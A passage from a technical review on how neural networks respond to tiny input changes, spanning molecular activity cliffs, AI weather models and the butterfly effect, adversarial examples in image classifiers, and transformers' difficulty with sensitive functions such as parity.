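A model using 11 features of the molecule's structure ranked the most cliff-prone position first 53% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. A chemist following its ranking would find that position after trying 2.1 positions on average instead of 3.1. The ranking was just as good on unfamiliar molecular cores.

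Cuccarese attributes this success to features that describe the surroundings of each position in three dimensions. But a model that used only the number of atoms and rings in the rest of the molecule ranked positions almost as well, scoring 0.909 compared with 0.910 for the full model and 0.839 for chance. A simpler explanation may be that the model is partly predicting the size of the swapped group, which the index divides by, since larger cores tend to go with smaller swapped groups. Ranking positions by core size, largest first, would be a useful comparison.

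Predicting which modification to make was much harder. A second model ranked 11 types of change, such as making the group larger or more fat-soluble, by their expected effect on potency. Its average rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.268, but a model trained on shuffled data reached 0.199. On unfamiliar cores the correlation fell to −0.31, meaning the ranking tended to run opposite to the measured effects. Cuccarese concludes that structure alone can indicate where to modify a molecule but not how, and recommends trying a varied set of changes at the chosen position.

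This limit is plausible because the model's input is only the molecule, and whether an extra atom strengthens or blocks binding depends on the shape and chemistry of the protein around it.

### Could measurement noise explain the errors?

Some cliffs may be measurement errors. Suppose each measured pKi has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, or about a factor of three in Ki. The difference between two measurements then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or 0.71. Two molecules with the same true potency would appear to differ at least tenfold about 16% of the time, and at least a hundredfold about 0.5% of the time. Noise of this size could create many weak cliffs but very few strong ones.

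Noise also makes any model look worse on cliffs, because selecting pairs with large measured differences selects molecules with large measurement errors. In this example, a model that knew every true potency would have an error of 0.5 on average. On false cliffs with a measured tenfold difference, its error would be

√(0.5²/2 + 1²/4) ≈ 0.61

The increase of 0.11 is close to the support vector machine's gap of 0.122, so noise could explain much of that gap if most cliffs were false. The proportion of false cliffs is unknown.

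Van Tilborg and colleagues tried to limit noise in the data by removing duplicates and outliers and checking how much repeated measurements varied. Noise is also a poor explanation for the differences between methods, since all of them are tested on the same measurements, although noisy training data may harm flexible networks more.

*Optimizing skin sensitization prediction across activity cliffs* (2026) points out that deleting cliffs as suspected errors discards the examples that show which small changes matter. Measuring both molecules again in the same laboratory would separate real cliffs from false ones.

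### How tiny errors limit weather forecasts

Every weather forecast starts from an imperfect estimate of the current atmosphere. If the errors in that estimate doubled every day, making it a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by about ten days, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Each further thousandfold improvement would add about ten more days, without limit.

In 1969 Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is less forgiving. Errors grow faster at smaller scales, and they spread to larger ones. Suppose an error takes six days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest, three days to reach the medium-sized ones from the next scale down, and half as long for each smaller step. However small the starting scale, the total never exceeds

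6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 days

Each further improvement in observations then helps forecasts less. In the research described here, the *butterfly effect* means this faster growth of smaller errors, not just the ordinary sensitivity of chaotic systems. This growth sets a fixed limit on how far ahead forecasts can reach.

Detailed simulations suggest that tiny errors grow in three stages. They first grow in storm clouds, where rising moist air releases heat, and the pattern of clouds becomes unpredictable within 6 to 12 hours. Waves and outflowing air then spread the errors over a wider area. Finally, the errors grow within large weather systems until, after about two weeks, even the largest patterns are unpredictable.

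### Physics-based and AI models after a tiny change

AI weather models learn from past weather records how the atmosphere changes over a fixed time step, often six hours, then apply that step repeatedly to forecast further ahead. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) compared one such model, Pangu-Weather, with ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of air flow.

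They ran each model five times from slightly different starting conditions on 26 June 2021. The differences came from the European weather centre ECMWF's estimate of the uncertainty in its own starting conditions. The researchers used them at full size and at 0.1% of that size. They measured how far the five forecasts had diverged with the *difference kinetic energy*, averaged over the globe at a height of about nine kilometres:

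DKE = variance of the east–west wind + variance of the north–south wind

With the full-sized differences, the two models behaved similarly. With the tiny ones, ICON's forecasts diverged very quickly, but Pangu's DKE grew by a factor of only 3.1 in three days, leaving it about 100,000 times smaller than ICON's. The two models predicted the actual winds about equally well, with Pangu marginally better.

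Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, repeated the 0.1% test with six AI models. To look for a limit on forecasts, they also used ten sizes of starting difference, from 100% down to 0.1%, and measured how long the forecasts took to diverge by a set amount.

| Model | Fast growth from tiny differences | Apparent limit |
|---|---|---|
| ICON, 2.5 km grid | Yes, about 100,000-fold in 12 hours | Not tested |
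| ICON, 20–80 km grids | Yes, somewhat slower | 12–13 days |
| Pangu, Aurora | No | None |
| FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors | No | None |
| FourCastNet and GenCast on graphics processors | Weak, from numerical noise | Unclear |
| NeuralGCM on graphics processors | Yes, from numerical noise | About 17 days |
| GraphCast | Yes, from numerical noise | 15–17 days |

Rounding errors alone made some AI models appear to show the butterfly effect. Graphics processors often calculate with fewer digits, which can introduce errors larger than the tiny differences under study. The fast growth of differences in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM vanished on ordinary processors, and GraphCast's differences became about five times smaller. The rounding noise was spread fairly evenly over the map, whereas ICON's differences grew mainly where it was raining.

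The ICON runs on coarser grids are an important control. AI forecasts tend to be blurry, and the 80 km version of ICON is about as blurry as most of them, but it still showed the effect. A lack of fine detail is therefore not a sufficient explanation.

These tests use ICON as the standard for comparison, as the Go tests use the examiner program. There is good evidence that ICON's behaviour is realistic, because small changes grow in the same way in theory and in other simulations, but nobody can observe this growth directly in the real atmosphere.

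Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, studied four newer AI weather models that generate many different forecasts from the same starting point. They compared 50 forecasts from each model with ECMWF's conventional set. In all four models, differences between forecasts spread from smaller to larger scales over time, as they should, and grew realistically at scales of 4,000 km and above.

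Chen and colleagues conclude that the four AI models struggle to reproduce the rapid growth of small-scale differences between forecasts. The clearest evidence comes from the version of NeuralGCM that generates multiple forecasts. At about 400 km, the differences between its forecasts started more than ten times smaller than those between ECMWF's and remained smaller. In the other three models, the differences started about as large as they could become at that scale, so they could not grow rapidly. The study used the models' own variation between forecasts rather than tiny perturbations, so it tests the butterfly effect less directly than Selz and Craig did.

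### Errors in the records or missing detail

Selz and Craig blame the training data. The weather records contain errors about a thousand times larger than the 0.1% differences, so models can't learn from them what such small differences do. Most of these models also learn to minimise their average error, which makes them predict the average of the outcomes possible given the records.

Averaging over the possible outcomes greatly reduces sensitivity to small input changes. Suppose the true value of some quantity is equally likely to be anywhere within 1 unit of the recorded value. Raising the recorded value by 0.001 removes the lowest 0.05% of the possible values and adds the same share at the top. The average outcome can change by at most 0.05% of the full range of outcomes, however sensitive the weather is to the true value.

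Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that the main cause is instead *coarse-graining*, meaning that the training data leave out small scales, short times or some variables. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a simplified system with 8 slow variables for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones for small-scale processes.

Networks that saw only the slow variables at widely spaced times forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks with the same design and training objective that saw all the variables at every time step showed rapid growth of small input changes, similar to the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The data came from a simulation, so errors in weather records could not have caused these results.

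The researchers also ran the four published versions of Pangu, which take steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hour. With shorter steps, tiny differences grew faster and came to resemble those in ICON, but the length of a useful forecast fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

The Pangu result has another possible explanation. The one-hour version applies its network 24 times for each forecast day, so errors have more chances to build up. Hassanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that some of the growth near the poles comes from this kind of instability, and that the fastest growth was not always where it was raining. But more frequent steps are not enough to produce the butterfly effect. In Lorenz 96, networks given only the slow variables mostly lacked it even with the shortest step.

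Coarse-graining also helps to explain how a network can run the weather backwards. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained one that was useful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for its forward counterpart. Solving the physical equations backwards fails almost at once because small errors grow rapidly. The network succeeded because it had learned a smoother system. In Lorenz 96, networks that saw all the variables also failed to predict backwards.

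Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that these results count against averaging as the primary cause, because networks trained to minimise average squared error did show rapid growth when they had complete data. But with complete data, the current state determines the next one, so there is nothing to average. Averaging matters again when fast variables are missing, because many outcomes are then possible. The two explanations are therefore compatible. Whether the missing information comes from errors in the records or from left-out detail, the network lacks what it needs to predict which small difference will matter.

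Models that produce a random sample instead of an average also lack the effect. The same reasoning may apply to them, since a tiny change in an imprecise record hardly changes the probability of each outcome.

### Why the same weakness costs accuracy only for molecules

Drug researchers know the exact structure of both molecules in a cliff pair. The model's input includes the difference between them, and researchers want a separate prediction for each molecule. A model that predicts nearly the same potency for both must be badly wrong about at least one.

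Weather forecasters don't know the state of the atmosphere to within 0.1% of their current uncertainty. Even if a model reacted perfectly to such small differences, the errors already in its starting state would far outweigh their effect. A forecast that averages over the possibilities can have a smaller error than one that follows a single possibility in full detail. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that AI models even benefit from their missing sensitivity, because they learn the average effect of small-scale processes on large weather systems without the rapid error growth.

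An AI weather model can therefore react too little to small changes, compared with the real atmosphere, and still make excellent forecasts. This would change if the starting conditions were known much more precisely. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect would begin to dominate once the uncertainty in those conditions fell to about 10–20% of its current level.

### Ensembles and simulated responses

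Forecasters run an *ensemble* of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions to estimate how uncertain the weather is. AI models make very large ensembles practical because they need much less computing time. In the 2023 comparison, each Pangu experiment took 16 core-hours, while the most detailed ICON experiment took 1.3 million core-hours. But a large ensemble is useful only if its forecasts diverge at a realistic rate.

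At current levels of uncertainty about the starting weather, AI models mostly respond realistically. The differences between Pangu's forecasts shrank during the first day and then grew at about the right rate. After three days, their difference kinetic energy (DKE) was 1.9 times lower than in ICON, a physics-based model. Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing butterfly effect harms ordinary forecasts. It may matter more in rare situations where small-scale errors spread unusually fast, such as severe storms over North America or tropical cyclones moving into cooler latitudes. An AI ensemble could then understate the uncertainty, although these studies did not test such cases separately.

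The missing effect matters more when researchers use AI models in place of experiments. A researcher relying on Pangu would conclude that better observations could extend forecasts indefinitely, and would greatly overestimate the benefit of a much better network of weather stations and satellites. Selz and Craig therefore trust conventional models more on this question. For an alternative view, they cite Vonich and Hakim, who have used machine learning to study predictability beyond 30 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues are more cautious about treating physics-based models as the standard, because those models have known flaws and AI models may represent error growth differently.

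Training could in principle add the butterfly effect to a model, but this would be awkward. Selz and Craig suggest training on ensembles that ICON generates from tiny differences. The resulting model would work only for differences of the size found in its training data, and it would learn to imitate ICON instead of the real atmosphere.

For long climate simulations, Hassanzadeh and colleagues are more concerned about the loss of small-scale information. Researchers often train climate models on data averaged over about 100 km and sometimes over whole days. These models can closely reproduce the statistics of the climate they were trained on. But simplified data-driven models with missing variables have failed to reproduce how a system responds to an outside influence, which is what a climate projection has to predict.

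## What local sensitivity says about generalisation

A network generalises if it makes good predictions for inputs outside its training data. AI weather models generalise well even though they react too little to tiny input changes, but the same weakness makes predictions about drug molecules worse. So no single rule connects a network's response to small changes with its accuracy on new inputs, although experiments have found a fairly regular link in image classification.

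### Sensitivity and accuracy in image classifiers

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured sensitivity with the *Jacobian*, a table of slopes. Each slope is the rate at which one class probability pᵢ changes as one colour value xⱼ changes. The norm of the Jacobian combines all the slopes into a single number:

‖J‖ = √(sum over all i and j of (∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ)²)

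Adding small random noise with a standard deviation of s to every colour value moves the list of probabilities a distance of about s × ‖J‖. If the norm ‖J‖ is 5, noise of 0.01 moves the list by about 0.05. The norm therefore describes the effect of random perturbations, not those found by search, and can be computed without labels.

Novak and colleagues trained thousands of fully connected networks, in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer. The networks had up to 65 layers and up to 65,536 units per layer. For the main comparison, they kept only networks that had learned all or nearly all of their training images, which left 2,160 networks for CIFAR-10. On all four image collections, networks with a lower average Jacobian norm had a smaller *generalisation gap*, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Novak and colleagues call the relation strong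 and show it in plots, but they don't report a correlation coefficient.

They also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single respect. The gap and the norm were both smaller with correct labels instead of random ones, with extra training images made by shifting and mirroring, and with small batches of images in each training step. The result for random labels makes sense because a network can memorise unrelated labels for similar images only by changing its prediction quickly from one image to the next.

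For a single image, the norm is a poor guide. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, the slopes for that class are roughly proportional to

p × (1 − p)

This is about 0.01 whether p is 0.99 or 0.01. A confidently wrong prediction can therefore look just as stable as a confidently right one. In the experiments, most images with the highest norms were misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms far below those of correctly classified ones.

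Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, avoided this problem by using the network's raw scores before it converts them into probabilities. They added random noise to each image and measured the variance of the resulting change in the average score. Across convolutional networks trained on part of CIFAR-10, the logarithm of this variance had a correlation of 0.97 with the logarithm of the test loss.

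The correlation was much weaker for four standard designs with test accuracies of up to 87%:

| Measure of sensitivity | Correlation with test loss |
|---|---|
| Response to noise, raw scores | 0.648 |
| Jacobian norm, raw scores | 0.414 |
| Response to noise, probabilities | 0.381 |
| Jacobian norm, probabilities | 0.116 |

The networks that gave the 0.97 correlation probably differed more from one another, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The scale of the scores may also contribute. Forouzesh and colleagues point out that dividing all of a network's scores by a constant lowers both its sensitivity and its loss without changing any classification. Some of the correlation could therefore reflect the networks' confidence rather than their accuracy.

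Their explanation for the link starts from the fact that training the same design twice gives two somewhat different networks. The more their predictions for a new image differ, the larger the expected error. Under strong simplifying assumptions, this variation is proportional to the response to input noise. For fully connected networks with random weights, the response to noise before training is proportional to

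(H/2)ᴹ

where M is the number of layers and H the number of units in each. Four layers of 500 units and five layers of 165 units give nearly the same value, 3.9 and 3.8 billion. After training, networks of these two shapes had the same sensitivity and the same test loss. The researchers found a similar pattern in one task without images, predicting house prices in Boston, but they do not claim that low sensitivity causes good generalisation.

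### Why the link cannot carry over to parity

Novak and colleagues attribute their result to the task, since slight changes to a natural image rarely alter what it shows. They warn against extending the result to tasks where this may not hold, such as weather forecasting.

For strings of bits, a short argument makes the warning exact. Let S be the probability that flipping a random bit of a random string changes an output. If a network is wrong on a share e of all strings, then

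|S(network) − S(true answer)| ≤ 2e

To see why, pick a random string and flip a random bit. Each of the two strings is equally likely to be any string, so the probability that the network is wrong about at least one of them is at most 2e. When it is right about both, its prediction changes exactly when the true answer does.

For parity, S is 1, so a network that is right 95% of the time must have a sensitivity of at least 0.9. Majority on five bits gives the wrong parity for 10 of the 32 strings, so its sensitivity must be at least 1 − 20/32 = 0.375, and it is exactly 0.375. If the true answer almost never changes, as with slightly altered photographs, the same inequality means that an accurate network must be almost completely stable.

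An accurate network therefore has to be about as sensitive as the true answer, and in Nim the required sensitivity varies between positions. But the right sensitivity doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a network that always outputs the opposite of the parity has the same sensitivity as parity, 1, and is wrong on every input.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

A change that nobody can see can turn a network's prediction from "dog" to "cat". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that such a network has still learned something general about dogs that people don't notice.

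They describe an image by its *features*, meaning any numbers that a program can calculate from it. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

average of min over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + Δ) > 0

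A *non-robust feature* meets the first condition but not the second. For example, a measurement that leans towards the correct class by 0.02 is non-robust if an attacker can shift it by 0.04.

To test whether real networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only non-robust features could help:

1. Train an ordinary network on ordinary images.
2. For each training image, choose a new class and search for a small perturbation that makes the network predict it.
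3. Label the perturbed image with the new class, so that a picture of a dog might have the label "cat".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels.
5. Test it on unchanged images with their correct labels.

The new classes were chosen either at random, so that the visible object gives no information about the label, or by shifting. Shifting gives every class the label of the next one in the list, which makes the visible object misleading. A network that learned to recognise the objects from these shifted labels would get every ordinary test image wrong.

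| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, shifted classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The new networks can only have learned to recognise cats from the perturbations, which look to a person like faint noise on pictures of other things. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

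This would also explain why perturbations made for one network often fool another, since both networks learn many of the same features. Ilyas and colleagues compared several network designs and found that those most easily fooled by another network's perturbations also learned the most from the mislabelled images.

### Some adversarial examples are just errors

The experiment shows that perturbations can contain useful features, but not that all do. Nakkiran replied in 2019 with perturbations designed to fool one network without fooling others. A new network trained on images with these perturbations learned nothing useful about ordinary images. Nakkiran also constructed a task with no useful non-robust features, and a network trained on a limited dataset with some wrong labels still had adversarial examples.

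Wallace raised a different objection in the same year. A trained network produces the perturbations, so the second network may partly be learning what the first one learned. Wallace found that a network can also learn to classify by training only on another network's mistakes, without any perturbation. On this view, the earlier result is a special case of wrong labels transferring what one network has learned to another. This weakens the claim that the images alone taught the second network, but the first network must still have learned something general that could be transferred.

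*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated the experiment and again found good test accuracy after training on images that look mislabelled. It also repeated a companion experiment with images that keep only the robust features. Ordinary training on those images produced accurate networks with some robustness, which ordinary training on ordinary images doesn't provide. But the study also describes "adversarial bugs", perturbations that involve no such features and exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

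Work on privacy provides more evidence that fragile features can support accurate predictions. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, studied face-recognition networks and attacks that try to reconstruct the faces they were trained on. Their method pushes a network towards non-robust features by reversing the usual steps of adversarial training. In one network, it cut the rate of successful reconstructions from 84% to 6.5%. The resulting networks were more accurate than those protected by rival methods but, as expected, also easier to fool.

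A failed reconstruction does not by itself show that a network relies on non-robust features, because the attack also failed on a network that had memorised faces with shuffled names. But that network identified only 0.1% of new photographs correctly, so memorisation can't explain the accuracy of the networks that Torp and colleagues trained with their own method.

An adversarial error shows that a network classifies images differently from people, but the network may still have done more than memorise its training images. The features it uses to recognise cats can work well on new photographs from the same source even if they have little to do with what makes something a cat.

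### Why robustness takes more data

A network that avoids fragile features has to learn from the others, and this can take many more examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that the number of extra examples can be large even in a very simple task. In their task, each example consists of d measurements, and each measurement is 1 or −1, depending on the class, plus random noise. The program has to learn the pattern of signs from examples.

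Suppose there are 10,000 measurements and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A simple method is to store one training example as a template, multiply each of its measurements by the matching measurement of a new example, and add up the results. If both examples belong to the same class, the sum averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600. The method is therefore right more than 99.9% of the time with a single training example.

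If an attacker can move every measurement by 0.5, the best attack lowers the sum by 0.5 times the total size of the template's entries. That total is about 40,700, most of it noise, so the attack lowers the sum by over 20,000 and nearly always reverses the prediction. Averaging ten training examples removes enough noise to reduce the total to about 15,000. The attack then lowers the sum by only about 7,500, and the method is right about 99% of the time.

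With more measurements, the gap widens. Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow in proportion to d to the power of ¼, so that one example is always enough without an attacker. With an attacker, every possible learning method needs at least about

ε² · √d / log d

examples, up to a constant factor, to do much better than guessing. Going from 10,000 measurements to a million multiplies √d by ten.

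The result depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied measurements that can only be 1 or −1 before the attack. Rounding each measurement to the nearer value undoes a small perturbation, so a robust classifier needs no more examples than an ordinary one. Handwritten digits, which are mostly pure black and white, resemble this case more than colour photographs do. The theorem therefore doesn't determine how many photographs a robust classifier needs, but the best CIFAR-10 networks use many synthetic images, which suggests that the 50,000 real ones are too few.

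In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter found another sign of a shortage of data. Ordinary networks can usually keep training after they have learned every training image without losing much test accuracy. In adversarial training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images, but on new images it peaks and then falls, by several percentage points on CIFAR-10. This *robust overfitting* also occurred on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a dataset of house numbers, under both L∞ and L2 limits.

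Stopping training when robustness on new images peaked was the most effective remedy. With this change alone, the basic method from 2018 matched nearly all the improvements claimed since. Other standard remedies for overfitting added little on their own. A network can evidently learn to resist perturbations of its training images without learning to resist perturbations of new ones, much as KataGo learned to beat familiar ring attacks but lost to those with new shapes.

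### Why robustness takes larger networks

Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that a smooth fit also needs more parameters, or adjustable weights, than an ordinary one. They measure smoothness by the *Lipschitz constant* L, the steepest slope of the network's output anywhere. The output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs, so a small L rules out large effects from small perturbations.

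As a rule of thumb, about n parameters are enough to fit n labels. Bubeck and Sellke showed that if the labels contain some random noise and the network fits them more closely than the noise allows for the true pattern, then, up to constants and logarithms,

L ≥ √(n · d / p)

where p is the number of parameters, d is the number of values per input, and the scale of the inputs is such that typical distances are about 1. Keeping L near 1 therefore takes about n · d parameters, or d times as many as an ordinary fit.

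The proof uses the fact that, in a space with many dimensions, a smooth function's values at most points typically differ by only about L/√d. The chance that a given smooth function matches n random label errors is therefore roughly e to the power of −n · d / L². A network with p parameters can represent only about eᵖ clearly different functions, so one of them is likely to match the errors only if p is at least n · d / L², which rearranges to the formula.

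For CIFAR-10, n · d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. For a network with 1.5 million parameters, the formula gives a slope of at least about 10. But the proof assumes that the data fill all d dimensions, which photographs don't. If d were 20, as one estimate for photographs of a single class suggests, a million parameters would be enough. Many common networks have between one million and 154 million parameters, so we can't tell from the theorem whether they are too small.

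The result also assumes that the network fits noisy labels closely and that its outputs do not depend too erratically on its weights. It gives only the minimum number of parameters needed for robustness, so a network with enough parameters can still be fragile, as large networks with standard training are.

### Why transformers prefer insensitive functions

The networks in the photograph results are too sensitive to small input changes, but on strings of bits, networks are often not sensitive enough. This tendency is especially strong in transformers, the design behind current language models.

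Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers with random, untrained weights mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity, and that this tendency was weaker in LSTMs. When both were trained to memorise random labels for 1,000 strings of 40 bits, the functions they computed grew more sensitive during training, but the transformers' final functions were less sensitive than the LSTMs'.

Such a preference helps with some tasks and hurts with others. The transformers failed to learn the parity of 40 bits, while LSTMs learned it easily. But when only 4 of the 40 bits counted, the transformers learned the rule almost perfectly, even with up to 20% of the training labels wrong. The LSTMs memorised the training strings and did little better than guessing on new ones. Parity of 4 bits out of 40 has a sensitivity of only 4/40, or 0.1. (On two collections of text labelled as positive or negative,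 the researchers didn't find that transformers ended up less sensitive than LSTMs.)

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains the preference through the effect of small changes to a transformer's weights. A transformer combines information from different positions by taking weighted averages. In a string of n bits, a single bit usually contributes about 1/n to such an average, which is too little to reverse the output when n is large.

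One part of the network can amplify this small contribution. *Layer normalisation* rescales a list of internal numbers:

new value = (old value − mean) / √(variance + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the numbers in the list are nearly equal, their variance is tiny and the division magnifies the differences between them. For example, if flipping one bit changes a number by 0.001 and the standard deviation of the list is also about 0.001, the change becomes about 1, which is large enough to matter.

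But this amplification works only while the numbers are almost equal. A small random change to the weights could raise their standard deviation to 0.01, which would make the amplification ten times weaker. The output would then no longer depend strongly on every bit.

Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility by the *sharpness* of a network:

sharpness = average over inputs and random weight changes of (new output − old output)²

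They prove that for outputs of 1 and −1, however small the weight changes, the sharpness on sufficiently long strings is at least about

average sensitivity / n

minus a term that becomes negligible in wide networks. For parity, this is 1. An output of 0, exactly halfway between the two answers, would also differ from the original by a squared distance of 1. For majority, whose average sensitivity grows only like √n, the bound shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer.

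The weights that let a network compute parity lie at a very narrow, steep minimum of the training loss. Training by small steps is unlikely to find this minimum, and a network whose weights are slightly off fails on long enough strings.

Their experiments agree with this. For strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length in transformers that had learned parity, and was orders of magnitude lower in those that had learned majority or to return the first bit. During training on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero. Another experiment trained transformers on random functions of 10 bits, using only some of the 1,024 possible strings. The functions they learned were less sensitive than the originals, and fitting them required less sharpness.

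The theorem applies only in the limit of long strings. It describes the loss landscape rather than the path training takes through it, so it helps explain the failure on parity but does not prove that training must fail.

### A theorem that rules out too much

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) look at the sensitivity of each string instead of the average, and ask how many strings have a sensitivity of zero. Parity has no such strings, while majority has very many.

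They consider a transformer with random weights, L layers and D internal numbers per position, and set the constant ε in layer normalisation to zero. With probability 1, for all sufficiently long strings of N bits, the number of strings with zero sensitivity is at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

The weights that compute a function with fewer such strings at every length therefore have zero volume in the space of possible weights, so random weights will practically never compute it. This bias comes from the design, since a function chosen at random from all Boolean functions has about a 37% chance of having no such string.

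The theorem correctly rules out parity, but it also rules out the function that returns the first bit. Flipping that bit always changes the output, so every string has a sensitivity of 1 and none has zero. Yet when Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on this function with 100-bit strings, all of them learned it perfectly, while those trained on parity did not learn it.

They attribute the conflict to the phrase "sufficiently long". For a network with 6 layers and 512 numbers per position, the formula gives N to the power of 37.6, where N is the string length in bits. At 100 bits, this is about 10⁷⁵, but only about 10³⁰ strings of that length exist. The bound can't hold for this network until the strings have more than 300 bits, and it may not hold until they are much longer.

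At any fixed length, the region of weights that computes a learnable function has nonzero volume. If a transformer returns the first bit with some margin, slightly different weights will too, because there are only finitely many strings of that length. The same reasoning applies to parity, so zero volume over all lengths can't explain why training at 100 bits finds one function and misses the other. Average sensitivity separates them better, since it is 1 for the first bit and 100 for parity.

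Real transformers use a small positive ε, and the theoretical limits on them are even stricter. Kövér and colleagues prove that on long enough strings, such a network can't compute any function with a fixed margin unless the answer is always the same. That would rule out majority too, which transformers learn easily in practice. But with six layers and a typical ε of 0.00001, the possible amplification is (1 + 316)⁶, or about 10¹⁵, so the theorem may not apply until strings are far longer than any computer could store.

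### Writing down intermediate steps

A transformer doesn't have to compute parity in one go. It can write down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on:

parity so far = previous parity ⊕ next bit

For the string 1011, it writes 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new digit depends on only two earlier ones, so flipping any other digit doesn't change it. The sensitivity of each step is at most 2, however long the string is.

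Hahn and Rofin prove the same for any calculation that reads a string one symbol at a time and remembers a fixed amount of information. When they trained a transformer to write out the running parity, its sharpness stayed low even for strings of around 300 bits. The final answer is as sensitive as before, but the network reaches it through many insensitive steps. The same applies when a language model works out a nim-sum column by column.

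Each step of the method must be very reliable. If each of 300 steps has an independent 0.1% chance of error, the final parity is right only about 77% of the time, including cases where an even number of errors cancels out. A model can therefore have learned the right procedure and still give different answers when it repeats the same task.

### Current models on repeats and close variants

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of inconsistency in 18 recent language models. Its 544 questions are short and need no special knowledge. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that change names, the order of clauses or details of a picture.

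Each model answered every question six times, without tools. If c of the six answers are correct, the single-try score for that question is c/6. The chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

(number of ways to choose 4 of the c correct answers) / 15

since there are 15 ways to choose 4 of 6. The family score multiplies this chance over the four questions, so it estimates how often 16 answers in a row would all be right. A single slip is costly. If a model gets one question right five times out of six and the other three every time, its average single-try score for the family is 96%, but its family score is 5/15, or 33%.

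The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries. Their family scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. Each of the five got at least one of 16 answers right in every family. Across all 18 models, the share of families with at least one right answer exceeded the family score by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

If the best models' errors were independent and equally likely on every question, a single-try score of 97% would give a family score of only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%. The actual average is much higher, so the models must be completely reliable on most families and make their errors on a few.

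The questions are harder for models than randomly chosen easy questions would be, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong in four tries. They selected the variants in a similar way. This resembles a search for adversarial examples, although most of the models they finally tested were not among those used for selection. The scores therefore don't show how often models fail in everyday use.

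People make mistakes on these questions too. Four people answered each original question, and 90.8% of their answers were correct. On 50 of the 136 originals, one of the four answered incorrectly. The best models thus do better than a typical person on a single try, though nobody tested whether people answer the variants consistently.

The family score also does not separate the two kinds of error. A variant keeps the logic of the original but may have a different answer, whereas a sound perturbation has a known effect on the answer. A model that fails on a picture with one more steaming mug may have overlooked the extra steam, which is excessive invariance, or been distracted by an irrelevant change. Some failures occur when the model gives different answers to the same question, with no change to the input.

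Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included a picture. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less on questions with pictures than on those with text and symbols, plausibly because step-by-step reasoning can break up a long calculation but can't easily recover a detail the model misread in a picture.
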